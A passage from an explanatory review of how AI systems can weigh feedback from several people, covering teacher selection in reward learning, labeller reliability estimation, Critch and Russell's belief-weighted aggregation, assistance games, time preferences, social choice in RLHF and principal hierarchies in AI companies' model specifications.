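| Most expert teacher, similar behaviours compared | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher, mixed criterion | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert teacher for each question more than tripled the reward for walking. The gain in balancing is less certain because results vary so widely across the five runs that chance could explain the difference. The last two rows concern another problem that experience counts reveal, which is that a teacher who knows only one of two behaviours cannot compare them well. Comparing similar behaviours makes it more likely that some teacher knows both, but it can also produce questions whose answers provide little information, which may be why it did worse in the balancing task.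 The mixed criterion also favours pairs on which the current reward estimates disagree.

The program was given every teacher's β in advance. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this would not be feasible with real people. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes known error rates, and studies which teacher to ask when the comparisons are random.

A less accurate teacher can be more informative than a near-perfect one. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant to her. Benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1. If application papers are worth 8, the best conference is one where 80 per cent of papers are applications, but if they are worth 6, another conference is slightly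 better. A near-perfect professor prefers applications to benchmarks every time in either case, so the answers show that applications are worth more but not how much more. A less accurate professor (β = 0.5) would prefer applications 82 per cent of the time in the first case and 62 per cent in the second, so a few dozen answers would probably be enough to tell which case is true.

Freedman and colleagues propose a method that plans ahead, called *active teacher selection*. Each day it either recommends a conference or gives up that day's recommendation to question a professor of its choice. They tested it on twenty versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 days each. It found the best conference about as reliably as the better of the simpler methods, but asked fewer questions at first and earned the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted. A version that could choose when to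 ask but not which professor to ask usually failed to identify the best conference.

The simpler methods were weak competitors, though. They explored at random for 50 to 200 days and then relied on the answers of a professor with β = 0.01. A noisy teacher is informative only if her mistakes become noticeably rarer as the difference in value grows, but this professor would prefer applications 50.7 per cent of the time in the first case and 50.2 per cent in the second. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers.

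### Estimating reliability from real labels

Freedman and colleagues note that labellers and researchers in three well-known RLHF projects disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time. Developers working with real labels have to infer who is reliable, and several recent papers propose methods for this.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Every comparison has an unknown true answer: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Every labeller has a table of probabilities for what she reports in each case. The method alternates between two steps:

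- given the labellers' tables, calculate how probable each answer is for every comparison;
- given those probabilities, recalculate every labeller's table.

A labeller's reliability is her average chance of reporting the true answer. Someone who guesses would have a reliability of 0.33. In MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 comparisons and 227 labellers, the average reliability was 0.65. Most of the labellers who scored below 0.4 had judged very few comparisons, so their low scores are weak evidence of their ability.

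The method drops comparisons that it classifies as ties, which made up 29 per cent of MultiPref, up from 12 per cent under equal votes. It gives the remaining comparisons more weight in training when reliable labellers agree. This adjustment is mild at the setting used in Huang and colleagues' scaling test, where a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.5. A three-to-two vote among equally reliable labellers counts 58 per cent as much as a unanimous vote.

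They applied the method to *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how often responses from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, beat those of older GPT-4 models on two standard tests.

| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
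| Equal votes, least confident labels removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability. The full method improved 32 of 36 results across two datasets, two models and three training methods, and lowered the other four by at most 1.1 points. Huang and colleagues mark fifteen of the improvements as statistically significant.

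It is less clear that the gains came from knowing the labellers. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label on each comparison as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. The method still helped. They take this as a sign that it can work without identities, but it may also mean that much of the benefit came from dropping disputed comparisons. Removing the same number of the most disputed comparisons, without estimating anyone's reliability, would test this.

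*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check whether users label attentively without needing a second labeller. A chatbot shows its users responses from two models, one known to be stronger, and records how often each user prefers the stronger model's response. Suppose attentive users prefer it 80 per cent of the time and careless users 50 per cent. An attentive user is then about seven times as likely as a careless one to prefer it in exactly eight cases out of ten. But an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless.

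*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns reliability to each comparison instead of each person. If the current model gives the reported preference a probability of 0.9, a comparison with reliability w has probability

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w).

At w = 1 the label counts as usual, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts in reverse. There are as many weights as comparisons, so the data alone cannot determine the weights. The method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable, and it looks for errors among those that fit badly.

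All these methods can mistake a minority's values for errors, because they judge a label by how well it fits other people's labels or the developer's expectations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests scoring each labeller on whether she gives the same answer on another day, when the wording changes, or when the responses appear in the opposite order. This score would then multiply her contribution to the loss. Someone who consistently disagrees with everyone else keeps her full weight, so this test is much better when labellers may have different values, but it cannot detect someone who is consistently wrong about a fact.

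Measuring a person's consistency also takes many repeated comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If ties are ignored, people who give their usual answer 80 per cent of the time would match their earlier choices at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But each person repeated only seven or eight comparisons, which is too few to tell which of the ten was the most consistent.

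### When principals expect different things

A system can use a principal's past answers to set a reliability weight, which is how much it trusts her next answer. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, found that differences in belief can also be a reason to change how much weight a system gives each principal's wishes.

Suppose Dora and Evan will soon share a gardening robot and must agree on its instructions before June. A vegetable garden is worth 10 to Dora and nothing to Evan, a flower garden is worth 10 to Evan and nothing to Dora, and a mixed garden is worth 7 to each. Dora thinks the probability of a dry June is 0.8, and Evan thinks it is 0.2. Everything grows equally well in any weather, so the forecast doesn't affect what to plant.

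If the robot always gives Dora and Evan equal weight, it plants the mixed garden, which gives each of them 7, for a total of 14 against 10 for vegetables or flowers alone. But both would rather instruct it to plant vegetables after a dry June and flowers after a wet one, because each expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from those instructions.

Critch and Russell call instructions *Pareto-optimal* if no others would give one principal more, by her own expectations, without giving another less. They prove that such instructions always maximise a weighted sum of what the principals expect before the robot has seen anything:

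w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

Each expectation is an average over the things the robot might observe, using that principal's own probabilities. The robot can choose a different action after each observation o, so after seeing o it should maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁|o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂|o].

Each principal's weight is thus multiplied by the probability she gave to what happened. After a dry June, equal weights become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Vegetables then score 4 × 10 = 40 and the mixed garden 4 × 7 + 7 = 35, so the robot plants vegetables. If a second event happened to which Dora had given 0.8 and Evan 0.2, the ratio would become 16 to 1, but if those probabilities were reversed, the weights would be equal again. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, as if the robot were uncertain whose view of the world was true.

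When the principals have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. When their beliefs differ, fixed weights can lead to a policy that both think is worse than an available alternative. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake 20. Giving the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour has an expected value of 27 to each, compared with 20 for splitting it. No fixed weights can produce this policy, since the colour doesn't change how much either of them wants the cake.

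### Should a good forecast buy influence?

Dora's correct forecast is no reason to think that her wishes for the garden matter more than Evan's. The usual defence of giving her wishes more weight is that the two made a bet. Both accepted the instructions because they expected to gain, so Evan cannot fairly complain that he lost.

But their expectations cannot both be right. Each expects 8, yet the garden the robot plants is worth 10 in total whatever the weather, 4 less than the mixed garden. A planner who cares about how well people's lives actually go could reasonably refuse to carry out the bet, even though both principals want it.

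The result also has the robot evaluate an action for each principal using that principal's beliefs. With equal weights, the fish at the dinner is then worth 7.2 to Dan, 7.2 to Ella and, if Fay thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being good, 1.2 to her. The total is 15.6, and the robot serves fish that its best-informed principal believes is probably bad. Dan would surely reconsider after hearing from Fay, but Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that people already know one another's beliefs and have finished revising their own. It therefore applies only to disagreements that remain after people have shared their beliefs.

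Small advantages in prediction add up over many observations. Suppose one principal correctly gives each of a hundred independent events a 60 per cent chance, while the other always says 50. If sixty of the events occur, the first principal ends up with about 7.5 times the weight of the second. A company with a forecasting department could gradually take control of a system that it shares with the public, without ever being right about what the system should do. Someone who had no part in agreeing the original terms, such as a child in the household, would have a particularly strong objection.

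The best argument for shifting weights applies to principals who can refuse to share an AI system. Critch and Russell have in mind nations that might share a powerful system or race to build their own. These nations may be more willing to share if each expects a better result from shared instructions that include a bet. A household would do better to give good forecasters more influence over the robot's predictions and keep the weights on people's wishes fixed. Dora and Evan can still bet on the weather with their own money.

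### Wishes shown by work

The weights are of little use if principals misrepresent their wishes. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system both try to achieve the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals, so the system has to learn them from what she does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people with different preferences. The people first work for themselves. The system infers their preferences from that work, then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

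Gibbard's theorem implies that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, but in this game they have to do work that is worth less to them in order to misreport. Suppose that an hour of picking apples is worth 5 to Gina, an hour of picking pears 4 and an hour of picking plums nothing. If she picks apples, the robot will conclude that the group wants plums. If she picks pears, it will conclude that the group wants pears, and each hour of its work will be worth 4 to her. By pretending to prefer pears, she loses 1 for every hour she works and gains 4 for every hour the robot works, so she has no reason to pretend if she works more than four times as long as the robot.

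Fickinger and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: if people obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own work, they do best by working honestly. The result holds without a dictator and with more than two alternatives. The condition becomes harder to meet as robots improve, because when a robot does nearly all the work, people lose little by misrepresenting their preferences in the small part they do themselves.

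### Patient and impatient principals

Principals may also differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose an impatient principal values each day at half the day before, while a patient one values it at nine tenths. In three days the robot will be able to do either something worth 10 to the impatient principal or something worth 6 to the patient one. If it weighs the principals equally today, the first option is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 and the second 6 × 0.9³ ≈ 4.4, so it plans to help the patient principal. If it weighs them equally again on the third day, it compares 10 with 6 and helps the impatient principal instead, abandoning its plan even though it has learned nothing new.

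*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this problem is general. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the present situation and action. Under conditions that include consistency over time, no Markovian reward can combine several Markovian objectives if their discount rates may differ. The system has to keep some record of the past, and Pitis shows that one additional number for each objective is enough.

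In the example, the robot would use the updated weights of 0.73 and 0.125 on the third day and keep to its plan. After ten days the patient principal would have about 357 times the weight of the other. Consistency thus favours patient people for the same formal reason that Critch and Russell's rule favours good forecasters, and an impatient person could object much as a poor forecaster could. Restarting the weights would treat her better, but the robot would again break its plans.

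### Who should answer, and how to count the answers

All these results take the list of principals as given. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should start with everyone a system will affect. If developers can't ask everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as some citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Developers have mostly recruited labellers through paid-work platforms instead.

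Conitzer and colleagues describe several places where a voting rule could enter RLHF. A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and an explicit rule could combine the rankings before developers fit a reward model. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict people's ratings from facts about them, and developers could combine the predicted ratings of a representative population. In a third proposal, the system simulates a vote every time it answers. It generates many candidate responses, predicts how a representative group would rate them and returns the winner.

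Predicting how people would rate responses can correct for an unrepresentative sample of labellers. Suppose that 80 per cent of labellers are under forty, and that 70 per cent of them prefer response A to B, while only 20 per cent of older labellers do. A wins with 60 per cent of the votes. If only half of the affected population is under forty, A's expected support falls to 45 per cent and B wins. This correction uses the labellers' ages as auxiliary information without assuming that either age group has better judgment. It requires that the older labellers resemble other older people, and a model that predicts preferences from age may misrepresent people who differ from most of their age group.

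The choice of rule also affects whether people report honestly. If three people would rate a response 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first person can lower the average to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. If the others still report 6, the median stays at 6 whatever she reports. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity, which requires treating all evaluators alike, should apply, since some evaluators have more experience and some influence one another.

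Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, extend the argument beyond feedback to what they call collective control. They write an AI system as

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ),

where X is a request, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i has said she wants from the system, and Y is the response. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses, and its stakeholders include education authorities, parents' associations and the universities. For any fixed request, f is a social choice function, so one can test it against the conditions of voting theory.

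Anonymity is a poor test, because a system that ignores everyone satisfies it. Bachmann and colleagues prefer to begin with *participation*, which requires that stating a preference never gives a stakeholder a worse response than staying silent. (Their printed formula reverses the comparison.) No language model will satisfy this condition perfectly, so they propose counting how often a model violates it. Another test compares the system's response with the one it gives when it ignores all the stakeholders. If everyone prefers the response that ignores them, consulting them did harm. They also suggest checking whether the system neglects the same group over many requests, for example by repeatedly leaving out small universities that offer suitable courses.

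Bachmann and colleagues would also give stakeholders a say at other stages, from whether to build the system to which data to train it on. Their proposal for labels distinguishes the same two kinds of question as the dinner example. Where a label has a right answer, a rule designed to find the truth can give reliable labellers more weight. Where people legitimately disagree, developers can keep the whole distribution of answers rather than force a single one. The proposal is a framework rather than a tested procedure, and they acknowledge that they haven't specified who the stakeholders are.

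### A fixed order of authority

Bachmann and colleagues leave the company that controls the system out of the list of stakeholders because it chooses f. AI companies' own specifications put the company first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's rules above the instructions of *developers*, the businesses that build products on its models, and developers above users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly ranks Anthropic first, then *operators* (its name for such businesses), then users, but says the order is not strict.

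In a vote, enough users could outweigh an operator, but their number doesn't matter when the principals have a fixed order of priority. If an operator restricts a model to questions about cooking, a million users who want help with tax returns cannot change that. Users decide whatever the company and the operator have left open, which in an ordinary conversation is nearly everything.

Applied strictly, such an order satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, since the company is the dictator. It also gives nobody a reason to misstate her preferences, because a lower-ranked principal can choose only among the options left to her and does best by choosing her favorite. The published orders have exceptions. Anthropic, for instance, lets operators limit what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against users' basic interests.

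The ranking of principals is based on responsibility, not on accuracy or how much each party has at stake. Operators accept the company's usage policies and answer for their products, while users are often anonymous. A patient may know more about her symptoms than the operator of a medical chatbot and have far more to lose, but neither fact raises her rank. Even where her authority is limited, she can still change the response by giving the system information about herself that changes what it should believe about her situation.

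A fixed order helps less among principals of the same rank. Under OpenAI's specification, a later instruction generally replaces an earlier one from the same level, so if Dan, Ella and Fay instruct one assistant in the same conversation, the last to speak may decide what they eat. Anthropic's constitution allows users to have authority over different matters, so that one might direct a project's design and another control its resources. A household could likewise let Fay decide whether the fish is safe, and then let all three vote on dinner.
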